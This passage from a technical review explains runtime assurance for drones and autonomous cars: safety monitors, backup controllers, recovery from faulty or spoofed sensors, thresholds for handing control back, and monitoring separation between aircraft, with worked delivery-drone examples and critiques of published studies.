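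Skoog now leads Level 5 Autonomy Labs, which is building a similar multi-monitor layer with Shield AI, a maker of software for military aircraft. The only account of the flight tests is the company's own, by Logan (2025), in *Resilient Shield*. In June 2025 a Cessna 170 carried a ground-collision monitor that issued "Pull Up" alerts for simulated terrain. In August, on a remote-controlled aircraft, the monitor took over from Shield AI's autonomy software, which had planned a route into simulated terrain. In November the team added a monitor for separation from other aircraft and flew four kinds of encounter, including a head-on approach and an overtake. In a combined test, with traffic to the right and terrain to avoid, the aircraft turned left and climbed.

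The combined test is the most relevant here, but a manoeuvre that satisfied both monitors was available, so the test gives little evidence of how the system ranks the monitors when no manoeuvre satisfies both. Logan does not say how many runs the team flew or whether any failed. The traffic sensor relied on other aircraft broadcasting their positions, and the company left those that do not for a later phase.

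Cars need a ranking too, because traffic rules can conflict. *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* (Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues, 2024) puts avoiding a collision first, followed by staying on the road, obeying traffic lights, keeping to the speed limit and making progress. Two rules about following the centre of the route come last. A car that cannot obey them all gives up the least important first, so it may exceed the speed limit to avoid a crash. When a separate monitor reports that perception has missed something, a neural network scores the car's plan against these rules and suggests a better plan if the score is too low.

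The aim is to avoid a fail-safe manoeuvre for every perception error, since some errors, such as missing a parked car far from the planned path, make no difference. On recorded driving scenes with simulated perception failures, the network had a false-positive rate of 8.1% and a false-negative rate of 8.5%. A car that made an emergency stop on every false positive would be unusable. Switching to another acceptable plan is much less disruptive, but the car still needs a simpler safety layer underneath because the network misses some cases.

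### The minimal risk condition

When a car cannot finish its trip, engineers want the response to end in a minimal risk condition. SAE International's J3016, the standard vocabulary for driving automation, defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. At Level 3 of SAE's scale, the system can rely on a person to take over. At Levels 4 and 5, it must be able to reach the minimal risk condition by itself, either by stopping in its lane or by first moving out of traffic.

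Where the car stops matters a great deal. Suppose it stops on a motorway just after a bend, where drivers behind can see only 80 m ahead. A driver travelling at 30 m/s who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 120 m to stop, and would hit the stationary car at about 22 m/s. If the car kept going at 15 m/s until it reached a hard shoulder, the same driver would need a gap of only about 41 m to slow to its speed without hitting it.

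Moving out of the way can also be the wrong choice. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The robotaxi stopped, but then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Its software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, for which pulling over is often a sensible response.

Stopping is harder still in flight. A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving to stay in the air, and a multirotor can hover only as long as its battery lasts. If hovering also uses 600 W, the delivery drone can hover for one minute and still reach the customer. It needs about 33 Wh to fly to the alternate pad and 20 Wh left at landing, so it can hover for 7 minutes and 40 seconds and still reach the pad. While it hovered, the oncoming drone would still come within 50 m, after about 37 seconds instead of 18.

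| Contingency | What the drone needs | When it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Hover | Working motors, a reliable position, spare energy | Traffic is approaching or the battery is low |
| Fly to the alternate pad | Working navigation and 53 Wh | The pad is occupied or the position data are false |
| Land at once | A reliable height and clear ground | People, traffic or water are below |

Landing immediately needs the least equipment but shifts the risk to people below. EVAA's forced-landing system picks a landing site, and NASA reports that it was at least as safe as human pilots flying by line of sight in rural and wilderness areas. Those results do not cover the streets where a delivery drone would work. Stopping is more often acceptable for ground robots, such as those that RobResilience halts.

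The system therefore has to keep checking which contingencies remain safe, even after choosing one. For example, the alternate pad may turn out to be occupied while the drone flying to it still has enough energy to go elsewhere.

### Regaining lost function

To recover, the system first isolates the faulty component so that its output no longer reaches the controller. It then re-estimates the vehicle's state from data that is still reliable, reconfigures itself to work without the component, and tests the new configuration before returning authority. If it doesn't re-estimate the state, it may disconnect a faulty sensor but keep using a position that the sensor has already corrupted.

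Researchers had built versions of the first two steps for drones and ground robots by 2022. *Assessment and Defense Methods* (2022), a summary of a workshop session, describes two designs that Karthik Pattabiraman of the University of British Columbia presented as alternatives to an emergency landing. One of them, PID-Piper, addresses a weakness of the standard PID controller, which corrects a vehicle according to its present error, its accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. The controller handles small faults well but overcompensates under attack. If an attacker makes a drone appear to be 5 m too far left, the controller pushes it to the right until the false reading shows it on course.

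PID-Piper adds a second controller, trained on sensor and waypoint data to predict what the vehicle should do. This controller takes over when the system detects an attack and stays in control until the attack ends. DeLorean handles attacks on several sensors at once. It identifies the attacked sensors, isolates them from the controller and substitutes other inputs. It also discards the corrupted states and replays earlier ones.

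The replay matters because detection takes time. Suppose an attack on the delivery drone's satellite receiver begins 100 seconds into the flight and the alarm comes at 102 seconds. The drone can return to its estimate from 99 seconds, then use its commands and accelerometer readings to work out where it has gone since. The stored history must start before the attack began, or the drone will rebuild its estimate from false data.

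The rebuilt estimate also gets worse with time. With an accelerometer error of 0.01 m/s², the position is wrong by 18 m after a minute and by 50 m, the whole required separation, after 100 seconds. The drone can use the estimate during a short attack, but the alternate pad is 200 seconds away, and to reach it the drone needs another source of position, such as a camera that recognises landmarks.

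### Choosing a safe moment to reconfigure

Reconfiguration can itself cause a failure if part of the system starts using the new arrangement while the rest is still using the old one. Software engineers Jeff Kramer and Jeff Magee introduced the idea of quiescence, a state in which it is safe to make the change. A component is quiescent when it has no unfinished exchanges, whether it or another component started them, and no component will start a new one that involves it.

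*Assured Mission Adaptation of Multi-Robot Systems* (Romeiro de Moraes, 2025) extends this idea to teams of robots in a framework called AMAR. Before a change, a robot has to be passive, meaning that it is carrying out no task and its actuators are off or in a safe position, and consistent, meaning that its state meets every precondition for the change. A drone in the air cannot switch off its motors, so the nearest equivalent would be a steady hover under the backup controller, using none of the components about to change.

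AMAR's example is a hospital robot that breaks down while carrying a refrigerated sample to a laboratory. A second robot has to take the sample, but a safety rule allows the drawer to open only beside a nurse or in the laboratory. The framework handles the transfer in three modes:

1. In nominal mode, the robots carry out the mission under the normal rules. A navigation failure ends this mode.
2. In quiescing mode, the robots involved stop their other activities. Monitors check that they are passive and consistent before a deadline. If they are not, the system abandons the change and informs the operators.
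3. In adapting mode, the robots transfer the sample under a relaxed rule that also allows the drawer to open for this purpose. Normal operation resumes only after a successful transfer.

Before deployment, engineers use FRET, a requirements tool from NASA, to check whether any controller could satisfy all the rules that apply in each mode. This check would reveal, for instance, that the original drawer rule makes a transfer impossible.

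In simulation, AMAR succeeded in 46 of 50 missions, and a baseline without quiescence succeeded in 25. The difference came entirely from the 25 missions in which the robot broke down after collecting the sample. AMAR completed 21 of these and exceeded the ten-minute limit in the other four, while the baseline completed none. Part of this gap comes from the scoring. The baseline failed because a robot tried to open its drawer away from the nurse and the laboratory, which AMAR's relaxed rule permits during a transfer. The experiment shows that AMAR reliably followed its own rules, but it is weaker evidence that the samples were safer.

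Romeiro de Moraes tested the monitors separately on 1,100 replayed sequences of events. They caught 773 of 1,000 violations and raised false alarms on 17 of the 100 sequences without violations. All 17 false alarms concerned the requirement to reach the laboratory within ten minutes. The monitors' precision was 98%, partly because so few of the sequences were free of violations. Many of the misses involved tight timing, which the monitors could overlook because they sampled the data only twice a second. They would need to sample faster before a vehicle could rely on them to determine when reconfiguration was safe.

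Other projects also verify a change before making it. The European project RoboSAPIENS, described in *Human-in-the-Loop Uncertainty Analysis in Self-Adaptive Robots Using LLMs* (2026), adds a step called Legitimate to the monitor-analyse-plan-execute loop. This step checks a proposed adaptation against the safety requirements before the robot uses it. In *Assured mission adaptation of UAVs*, Zudaire, Nahabedian and Uchitel automatically generate a controller that guarantees a correct transition from a drone's old mission to a new one, even if the new mission needs additional software for sensors or actuators.

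### Why return needs a stricter threshold than takeover

Suppose the backup takes over when the delivery drone is less than 10 m from a fence and returns control when it is more than 10 m away. A faulty planner moves the drone towards the fence at 1 m/s, and the backup moves it away at the same speed. With five checks a second, the drone moves back and forth between 9.9 m and 10.1 m, and control switches 300 times a minute. If the backup keeps control until the drone is 15 m away, each controller runs for five seconds at a time, and control switches 12 times a minute. The planner is still faulty, so the system should also count takeovers and stop returning control after, say, the third.

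Designers can calculate both thresholds. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common method for takeover, which starts from the states where the backup can still recover and subtracts the most that the state can change between two checks. If the drone's safety margin h can shrink by at most 15 m/s and the monitor checks every 0.2 seconds, the backup takes over at h = 3 m. For return, *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) requires

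h ≥ mη|dh/dt|

where η is the time between checks and m is the number of checks for which the planner should be able to keep control. With m = 25 and a margin that is changing at 3 m/s, the planner gets control back at 15 m. A second condition keeps the vehicle far enough from its other limits for the same number of checks. Designers could guarantee 25 checks without a takeover by assuming the fastest possible change, but the threshold would then be 75 m, and the backup might stay in control much longer than necessary.

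The same paper treats the return condition as a matter of convenience, because the takeover test still protects the vehicle after control returns. This is right only if switching does no harm in itself. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, point out that switching between two controllers can make a vehicle unstable even if each controller is stable on its own. They therefore require a dwell time, a minimum period under the backup. The primary controller regains control only if

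x′ is in the safe set, and t ≥ t_B + T_d

where x′ is the state its next command would lead to, t_B is the time at which the backup took over and T_d is the dwell time. They designed this for a parcel robot that has to stay within 1 m of its path along a pavement.

In the same group's later design, described in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026), a backup takes over at the edge of one region and returns control only once the robot is inside a smaller one. The robot can also choose among several backups, for example to recover faster. Its switching decisions took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the time between commands.

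*Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints* (2026) argues that such limits on switching are usually unnecessary with a good anti-windup scheme, which stops an idle controller from accumulating error while another is in charge. It acknowledges that noisy measurements can cause rapid switching, and even chaotic behaviour. However, its argument concerns switching among ordinary PID controllers, whereas in runtime assurance the planner regaining control may be faulty, and a smooth handover doesn't fix that.

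A takeover is also evidence that the planner may be faulty. In the earlier example of rare faults, an alarm raised the probability of a fault from 0.1% to 9%, so conditions that justified trusting the planner before the alarm are no longer sufficient. The system can test the planner by letting it propose commands while the backup flies. The monitor checks these commands without sending them to the motors. Suppose a faulty planner has a 10% chance of proposing an unsafe command each second, and a healthy one never does. After 30 seconds without an unsafe command, the probability of a fault falls from 9% to about 0.4%. After about 44 seconds, it is back to 0.1%. This test doesn't work against an attacker who waits for the planner to regain control before sending unsafe commands.

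### TRACER and recovery under attack

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, studied recovery for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a suitable distance from the one in front. Their system starts from a standard mathematical model of car-following and calculates how strongly the car's acceleration should react to three quantities:

- the gap to the car in front, where a larger gap should mean more acceleration
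- the relative speed, where a car in front that is pulling away should mean more acceleration
- the car's own speed, where a higher speed should mean less acceleration

The researchers ran simulations without attacks and recorded the lowest and highest values of each sensitivity in steady traffic. TRACER takes over when any of the three sensitivities falls outside its recorded range. For the gap, the sensitivity is 2ζ(s*)²/s³, where ζ is the car's maximum acceleration, s* is the gap it should keep and s is the measured gap. If an attack hides the car in front and the measured gap doubles while the speeds stay the same, the sensitivity falls to an eighth of its normal value. This drop is easy to detect because the range is based on steady traffic.

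Once triggered, a neural network estimates the car's true state from its last eight readings, and a second network chooses the next speed. The researchers trained one version of the second network on clean data and another on data with added noise. They then adjusted the noise-trained version so that its driving resembled the clean data, and used this adjusted version for recovery.

The simulation had six cars on a 300-metre ring road, with attacks lasting 30 seconds. The trigger worked in all ten episodes of each of the six attacks, within 0.1 seconds for five of the attacks. It took 8.68 seconds on average for the sixth, which freezes the speed reading at its value when the attack starts. In steady traffic the frozen reading is almost correct at first, so nothing looks wrong until the real speed drifts away from it. A system that replays earlier states would need a history at least as long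 as this delay.

During recovery, the gap differed from its value without an attack by 0.21 to 0.41 m on average, depending on the attack. For every attack, TRACER had the smallest gap error of the seven methods compared, though for two attacks it beat the next best method by less than a centimetre. The smallest gap during recovery stayed within 0.3 m of the normal 33.4 m.

The comparison with a transformer (a type of neural network) under the frozen-speed attack is harder to interpret. The transformer had half TRACER's speed error but a gap error of 10 m. Yang and colleagues use such results to argue that restoring the speed does not restore the gap. But an average speed error of 0.06 m/s can change the gap by at most 1.8 m in 30 seconds, so most of the 10 m must have another cause, such as a wrong starting gap.

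The published recovery procedure has the weakness described above because it uses the same limits for takeover and return. It checks the incoming data at every time step and resumes normal cruise control as soon as all three sensitivities are back in range. The data may still be false then, so an attacker who keeps the values in range can cause control to return to the controller that relies on the false data. The procedure has no dwell time, and the paper doesn't report how often control switched back and forth or how often the trigger fired without an attack. The equations for the recovered gap also use the correct speed of the car in front, which some of these attacks falsify.

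TRACER also departs from the Simplex principle of using a simple, verified backup, since its recovery controller is a neural network with no proof of safety. *Assessment and Defense Methods* reports that Miriam Gruber and Jan Lange of Volkswagen, at the 2022 workshop, considered AI-based responses to attacks too risky, partly because there was too little real-world data to train on. That objection still applies to TRACER, because its driving data came from a simulation calibrated on real cars and its attacks were all simulated. A cautious designer could use TRACER's trigger and state estimate but keep a conventional controller that increases the gap.

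### Automatic return or waiting for a person

In his interview with Aviation Week, Skoog presented Auto GCAS's immediate return of control as the general pattern for runtime assurance. This pattern suits hazards that the system can measure directly. Once the aircraft is clear of the ground, the takeover is no longer needed, and the system can act again if the pilot is still unconscious.

Requiring a person to approve every return to normal operation would be impractical. In the earlier example of eight false alarms in a ten-minute flight, an operator who spent one minute on each would be busy for most of the flight and would probably start approving returns without looking closely. The drone also uses energy while it waits, and the operator may be seeing the same falsified position data that the drone receives.

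A person is more useful when the system cannot tell why the takeover happened. Maintenance staff can inspect a sensor, compare the flight with others in the fleet or notice that somebody has changed the software. These checks take longer than a drone can hover, so in practice the drone should usually land first. The return rule can therefore depend on the cause:

| Reason for the takeover | Who returns control | Evidence needed |
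|---|---|---|
| Another aircraft came too close | The system | The return threshold and dwell time are met, and the plan is still achievable |
| The planner proposed an unsafe command for no clear reason | The system, but only once or twice per flight | The planner's proposals pass the monitor's checks while the backup flies |
| A sensor failed and others can replace it | The system, with a lower speed limit | The remaining sensors agree with each other |
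| Someone may have falsified data or altered the software | A person, after landing | Staff have found the cause and restored trusted software |

These rules are a proposal based on the arguments above, and no experiment has compared them with a single rule for all causes. If the operator does not reply, the default should be for the backup to keep control and fly to the alternate pad if it can. If the system treated silence as permission, an attacker could jam the radio link and have control returned to a compromised planner.

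## Monitoring separation from other vehicles

The delivery drone must stay at least 50 m from other aircraft. Its monitor has to predict a violation early enough for the drone to turn away, using position data that are never exact.

### What counts as too close

The separation minimum is the smallest distance a vehicle must keep from others. Rahman, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms*, call an actual breach of this minimum a loss of separation. A conflict is a breach that the monitor predicts will happen within a set look-ahead time, so one aircraft can still prevent it by turning soon enough. The minimum is typically about 5 nautical miles (9.3 km) for crewed aircraft and 50 to 200 m for drones.

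Pilots who fly by sight have no such number. The rules tell them to stay "well clear" of other aircraft and leave the distance to their judgement. Software needs a definition it can calculate. Bahari Kordabad, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Intent-Aware MPC for Aircraft Detect-and-Avoid with Response Delay*, use one from a standard for uncrewed aircraft, under which two aircraft are no longer well clear when three conditions hold at once:

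- At their present speeds and headings, they would pass within 4,000 feet (1,219 m) of each other horizontally.
- They are no more than about 35 seconds apart.
- Their heights differ by 450 feet (137 m) or less.

A near mid-air collision is a pass within 500 feet (152 m) horizontally and 100 feet (30 m) vertically. These distances suit large aircraft. If two delivery drones with a minimum separation of 50 m passed 60 m apart at the same height, the pass would count as a near mid-air collision even though they had kept that separation.

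An aircraft that has to manoeuvre at the last moment to avoid another has usually lost separation already. *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model* (2023) treats the need for such a manoeuvre as a sign that the aircraft without right of way failed to stay well clear.

### Predicting the closest approach

The usual prediction assumes that both aircraft keep flying straight at a constant speed. Let x be the other aircraft's position relative to the drone, and let v be the drone's velocity minus the other aircraft's. The time until the closest point of approach (CPA), and the distance between the aircraft at that point, are

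t_CPA = (v · x) / |v|²

d_CPA = |x − v t_CPA|

If d_CPA is smaller than the separation minimum R, the other aircraft will come within R of the drone after

t_in = t_CPA − √(R² − d_CPA²) / |v|

The monitor reports a conflict when d_CPA is below R and t_in is below the look-ahead time.

In the example flight, the other drone is 600 m ahead and 10 m to one side, and both fly at 15 m/s in opposite directions. This gives x = (600, 10) and v = (30, 0), so the drones will be closest in 20 seconds, when they are 10 m apart. They lose separation after 20 − √2400/30, or about 18.4 seconds. With the 15-second look-ahead that Rahman and colleagues use, the monitor would report the conflict when the drones were about 500 m apart.

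The method needs no flight plans, so it is useful for aircraft with unannounced routes. But it misses conflicts that a planned turn will create. Rahman and colleagues suggest running the same check on an aircraft's planned velocity and forbidding any change of course that would cause a conflict within the look-ahead time.

### Three layers of protection

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, divides collision prevention into three layers. Strategic conflict management arranges routes and schedules, often before departure, so that few aircraft come near each other. Separation provision, the tactical layer, changes an aircraft's path during the flight to maintain the minimum separation. Collision avoidance takes over when separation has failed and a collision may be seconds away.

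*The Viability of Digital Flight, Part 2* (Wing, Lacher and colleagues, 2025), a NASA concept paper, notes that ICAO does not let designers count collision avoidance when they calculate whether separation provision is safe enough, so good collision avoidance cannot make up for poor separation provision. The paper finds that separation provision, the layer between advance planning and collision avoidance, is the least developed for automated aircraft. Traffic-management services for drones mostly settle competing claims to airspace in advance, and current detect-and-avoid systems react at short range, without information about where the other aircraft intends to go. Air traffic controllers, by contrast, consider each aircraft's route and destination when they separate it from others.

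One way to fill part of the gap is to have aircraft take turns at busy places. *Separation Assurance in Urban Air Mobility Systems using Shared Scheduling Protocols* (Murthy, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) adapts methods that computers use to share a processor or a network cable. When several air taxis approach a crossing between flight corridors, one protocol lets the aircraft nearest the centre go first while the others slow down or hover. In simulation, the protocols reduced losses of separation to zero, but flights took longer as traffic grew. When some aircraft ignored the protocol, separation was no longer guaranteed, although the results were still better than with no protocol. Fixed-wing aircraft could not take part because they cannot hover.

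### How ICAROUS divides the work

NASA's ICAROUS is a software architecture that keeps small drones away from other aircraft and out of forbidden areas. Consiglio, Muñoz and colleagues, in *ICAROUS*, describe the first version. The second, which Balachandran, Muñoz and colleagues, in *Independent Configurable Architecture for Reliable Operation of Unmanned Systems*, present, has four kinds of component:

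- Conflict monitors look for predicted violations involving other aircraft, geofences or the flight plan. They report how severe each conflict is, how soon the violation will happen and when it will be too late to prevent it.
- Conflict resolvers calculate new paths that avoid one or more of these violations.
- Mission managers do the drone's actual job, such as inspecting a power line.
- The decision maker ranks the conflicts and calls the resolvers. It ignores the mission managers until every conflict is resolved.

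A monitor can also propose a quick manoeuvre that prevents the conflict it detects, without checking what else the manoeuvre might cause. The drone in the earlier example could steer into the crane for this reason.

The traffic monitor uses DAIDALUS, a NASA software library, to calculate conflict bands. These are the ranges of heading, speed, climb rate and height that would take the drone too close to another aircraft. Any value outside the bands is acceptable. If every option would take the drone too close, DAIDALUS calculates manoeuvres that restore separation as soon as possible with the least risk of collision.

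The first version of ICAROUS applies the Simplex arrangement to a single decision, the choice of manoeuvre. An unverified optimiser may choose among the acceptable manoeuvres, for instance to shorten the detour, and a verified function then checks the choice. If the optimiser finds no answer, a verified resolver still supplies a correct manoeuvre, though it may be inefficient.

NASA proved the core algorithms correct in a theorem prover, but the traffic prediction assumes that other aircraft don't manoeuvre, so the proofs don't cover an aircraft that suddenly turns towards the drone. The flight tests were also undemanding. Balachandran and colleagues set the well-clear zone to a cylinder with a radius of 12 m, kept the aircraft at different heights for safety and had them exchange positions by radio. In the encounter they illustrate, the drone steered around a vehicle that was on the ground.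 The tests showed that the components worked together, but they are weak evidence that the system could handle a head-on encounter at 30 m/s.

### The four functions applied to separation

The monitor detects conflicts by recalculating the closest approach for every nearby aircraft each time new data arrive. It also has to check the data.

Protection blocks commands that would create a conflict or make an existing one impossible to escape. Conflict bands work well for this because the safety layer can check the planner's proposed heading against the forbidden ranges and allow any heading outside them. The last-moment dodge is also protection, as is the F-16's automatic pull-up.

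The response is a new path, which may take the drone to one side, to another height or to a place to wait. In ICAROUS, the decision maker and the resolvers select this path.

To recover, the drone must rejoin its route, but if it turns back as soon as the conflict disappears, the turn may recreate the conflict. Bahari Kordabad and colleagues report that this happened in earlier simulations of ACAS Xu, a standard system that advises the remote pilots of uncrewed aircraft how to avoid traffic. Aircraft repeatedly turned away from each other and back towards their courses without reaching their destinations, a condition known as livelock. ACAS Xu uses each aircraft's position and motion, but not its destination. The drone should therefore run the conflict check on its intended return path, with a wider margin than the one that triggered the detour.

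### When the delivery drone has to turn

Suppose the two drones are exactly head-on and the other one keeps flying straight. The delivery drone can accelerate sideways at 2 m/s², and it needs 2 seconds to confirm the conflict, choose a manoeuvre and begin it. The measured positions of the two drones may be wrong by a total of 20 m.

1. To be sure of 50 m, the drone has to aim for a measured offset of 70 m.
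2. From ½ × 2 × t² = 70, reaching that offset takes √70, or about 8.4 seconds.
3. With the 2-second delay, the drone needs about 10.4 seconds, during which the gap closes by 311 m.
4. The other drone should still be 70 m ahead at that moment, so avoidance must start when they are 311 + 70, or about 381 m, apart.

This is the head-on formula from NASA's verification work, with the position error added to the required distance. It is slightly conservative because the drone gains some sideways separation before the other aircraft gets close. Tracking the distance between them throughout the manoeuvre gives a minimum of about 329 m.

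When the drones are 381 m apart, they are about 11 seconds from losing separation, so a monitor that looks ahead less than 11 seconds would report the conflict too late. The other drone came into view at 600 m, so the monitor has about 7 seconds to collect more readings before it must decide.

The trigger distance changes with the delay and the position error as follows:

| Delay | No position error | 20 m error | 40 m error |
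|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 292 m | 351 m | 405 m |
| 2 s | 322 m | 381 m | 435 m |
| 4 s | 382 m | 441 m | 495 m |
| 12 s | 622 m | 681 m | 735 m |

Each second of delay adds 30 m. Position error adds more than its own size, because the other drone keeps approaching while the delivery drone covers the extra sideways distance. Raising the error from 20 to 40 m adds 54 m.

Bahari Kordabad and colleagues use delays of 1 second for an automatic response, 4 seconds for a quick remote pilot and 12 seconds for a slower pilot who may also talk to a controller. In this encounter, the slower pilot would respond too late even with perfect position data, because the drones first detect each other when they are 600 m apart.

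If both drones moved 35 m in opposite directions, avoidance could start at about 307 m. But if each chose its direction independently and both moved the same way, the manoeuvres would not increase their separation. The monitor should rely on the other aircraft's manoeuvre only if both aircraft follow a common rule or have agreed on a manoeuvre.

### What uncertainty does to detection

Position errors make the result of a yes-or-no test probabilistic. Rahman and colleagues added random errors to simulated encounters in which the loss of separation was exactly one look-ahead time away. The monitor reported the conflict in about 47% of cases with position errors and 48% with velocity errors. A rate near half is expected at this threshold because an error is about as likely to make the conflict look further off as nearer. The paper is inconsistent about the size of the position errors, giving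 30 m as both the radius that contains 95% of them and their standard deviation. It also derives a standard deviation of 6.1 m from that radius, which is half the correct value.

A missed conflict at the threshold does little harm if later readings reveal it. The harder case is an aircraft that will pass just inside the minimum. For a pass at 45 m with a 50 m minimum, Rahman and colleagues calculate the chance that the monitor never reports the conflict:

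| Look-ahead time | Chance of no detection before separation is lost |
|---|---|
| 5 s | 0.319% |
| 6 s | 0.089% |
| 7 s | 0.025% |

Each extra reading cuts the chance to a little over a quarter of its previous value, because the calculation treats the errors in successive readings as independent. But a satellite receiver that is 10 m off now will probably be about 10 m off a second later. Bahari Kordabad and colleagues model position errors this way, with a correlation of 0.997 between successive steps. Under that assumption, a few more readings would help far less than the table suggests.

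### What uncertainty does to avoidance

Errors also affect the choice of manoeuvre. Rahman and colleagues compared two methods. The velocity obstacle method finds the velocities that lead to a conflict and makes the smallest change in the drone's velocity that avoids them. Modified voltage potential pushes the drone away from the other aircraft's predicted position at the closest approach.

The difference was largest when two aircraft flew at the same speed with headings only 2 degrees apart. With position errors, the aircraft stayed more than 50 m apart in over 98% of encounters under the voltage method, but came closer than 50 m in about 96% of encounters under the velocity obstacle method. The velocity obstacle method makes the smallest change, which leaves the predicted miss distance near zero, so the next noisy reading can put the other aircraft on the opposite side and reverse the turn.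 The voltage method pushes harder, which settles early on which side the aircraft will pass. Both methods worked when the headings differed by 30 degrees. The paper conjectures that the most robust method always maximises distance at the closest approach, but it tested only two methods, in encounters between two aircraft at a constant height.

The direction of the error in an aircraft's estimated position matters as well as its size. *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone* (Callari, Kamon and colleagues, 2026) studies the last-moment layer for Amazon's delivery drones, which detect other aircraft less than a kilometre away. A camera measures the direction to an aircraft accurately but its distance poorly, so the estimated positions spread out along the line of sight. At the closest approach, the other aircraft's possible positions lie near a plane that contains both aircraft's directions of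 flight. Steering at right angles to this plane takes the drone away from all the likely positions at once, whereas steering straight away from the single best estimate can leave it close to the plane.

The team tested both policies on 10,000 simulated encounters with crewed aircraft. Without avoidance, 980 ended in a collision, which for most aircraft types meant coming within 7 m horizontally and 3.5 m vertically. Steering away from the best estimate reduced collisions to 81 (8.3% of the original number), and steering away from the plane reduced them to 34 (3.5%).

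These totals look better than they should because hot-air balloons accounted for 566 of the 980 collisions, and both policies prevented all but one of those. For the other aircraft, about 19% of collisions remained under the first policy and 8% under the second. The ranking also depended on how far the drone could move. Both policies could move it up to 30 m in any direction, but when the team halved the vertical limit, the first policy did better, leaving 8.8% of collisions, compared with 12.7% for the second. The second policy lost much of its effect because it mostly moves the drone up or down.

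Delay and sensor error are worse together than separately. Bahari Kordabad and colleagues compared ACAS Xu with their own controller in encounters between two aircraft. With only one aircraft equipped, ACAS Xu failed to keep them well clear in the following shares of runs:

| Response delay | Without sensor errors | With sensor errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 12.5% | 27% |
| 4 s | 12.5% | 29% |
| 12 s | 12.5% | 51% |

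The controller plans two minutes ahead, using the other aircraft's destination, and revises the plan every second. To compensate for a 12-second delay, it carries out the command that the plan made 12 seconds ago scheduled for the current moment, instead of carrying out that plan's first command late. With sensor errors, it lost well clear in 12.5%, 0% and 12.5% of runs at the three delays.

The comparison is uneven. The new controller's advantage comes partly from receiving the other aircraft's destination, which ACAS Xu does not use, and partly from aiming for a separation of 1.8 nautical miles (3.3 km), far more than the 4,000 feet in the well-clear definition.

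### Choosing the minimum

The delivery drone's 50 m distance was given, but in practice someone has to justify such a figure, and research offers limited help. *Corridor Design and Separation Definition in Advanced Air Mobility* (Vinogradov, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) screened 2,039 records on electric air taxis and freight aircraft, published up to June 2024, and kept 62 studies. Only about a quarter of these dealt with separation distances between aircraft.

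The studies group the factors into vehicle characteristics (such as speed and detection range), errors in navigation and control, and surroundings, including wind and the turbulent wake behind other aircraft. Researchers derive separation distances from collision-risk models, airflow calculations, simulations or records of past flights. The review finds that the field still relies heavily on standards made for conventional aviation, and it found no comprehensive study of corridors shared by piloted, partly automated and fully autonomous aircraft. It also notes that existing definitions omit battery charge, although a drone with little energy left may be unable to complete an evasive manoeuvre. The review excluded small drones, so its findings apply to the delivery flight only by analogy.

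Wing and colleagues propose that the minimum separation depend on how well an aircraft can manage conflicts. An operator would demonstrate the combined performance of its surveillance, communication, navigation and other systems, and the regulator would approve a level called Required Conflict Management Performance (RCMP). An aircraft approved for RCMP 1.0 could fly as close as 1 nautical mile to another. Aircraft with better equipment could be approved for a lower RCMP value and fly closer at the same risk of collision.

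When two approved aircraft meet, both use the larger of their two approved minimum distances. If the delivery drone's minimum is 50 m and the other drone's is 80 m, the required distance becomes 80 m and the target offset, including the 20 m error, becomes 100 m. Reaching that offset takes 10 seconds, so the delivery drone has to act at 460 m instead of 381 m. If an aircraft's command link degrades in flight, the aircraft switches to a larger minimum until the link recovers. When an approved aircraft meets one operating under conventional flight rules, it uses the existing well-clear or air traffic control distances.

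A later stage would let two aircraft use the smaller value if they could exchange warnings and agree on manoeuvres directly. Wing and colleagues assume that position error did not determine the two values. This assumption is essential because communication between aircraft doesn't improve a poor position estimate.

The proposal fits runtime assurance well because the monitor could respond to a degraded sensor by selecting a limit that regulators had approved in advance. But the paper gives no method for calculating the limits, and regulators would first have to settle on an acceptable risk of collision. They have no measured baseline, because nobody has quantified the risk that remains after pilots look out for traffic or controllers separate it. The paper also suggests, by analogy with a navigation standard, that aircraft might meet the minimum in 95% of cases, counted by encounter or some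 other measure. If one encounter in 20 could end below the minimum, the minimum would be a target for average performance, and the monitor would need a separate hard limit closer in.

### The cost of large margins

A larger margin covers more errors but also produces more nuisance alerts. If other aircraft pass at every distance equally often, a monitor that alerts at 70 m raises 40% more alarms than one that alerts at 50 m. Two in seven of the 70 m monitor's alarms concern aircraft that would have stayed more than 50 m away. Each unnecessary detour takes time and energy.

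Margins also take up airspace. If drones fly in a line at 15 m/s, 50 m apart, 1,080 can pass a point each hour, and doubling the distance halves that number. If they are spread over an area at one height, doubling the distance cuts the number that fit to about a quarter. Wing and colleagues warn that separation distances designed for air traffic control could leave a drone or air-taxi service with too few flights to be profitable.

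The most serious drawback of avoidance is that it can create new dangers. In the Amazon simulations, 48 of the 81 collisions that remained under the first policy occurred in encounters that would have ended safely if the drone had done nothing. The same was true of 9 of the 34 under the second policy. In dense traffic, a drone that avoids one aircraft may move into the path of another, which then has to move as well. Rahman and colleagues call this a domino effect and link it to aircraft that resolve conflicts locally, without information about the whole traffic situation.

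Amazon limits the problem by keeping the drone inside a tube around its planned route, with a radius of 30 m in the simulations. To avoid a conflict, the drone moves to the tube's edge, flies parallel to its route and returns 20 seconds after starting the maneuver. The delivery drone's 70 m sidestep would not fit in that tube, so an operator needing both the tube and the 50 m minimum would have to resolve most conflicts earlier, by changing speed or route.

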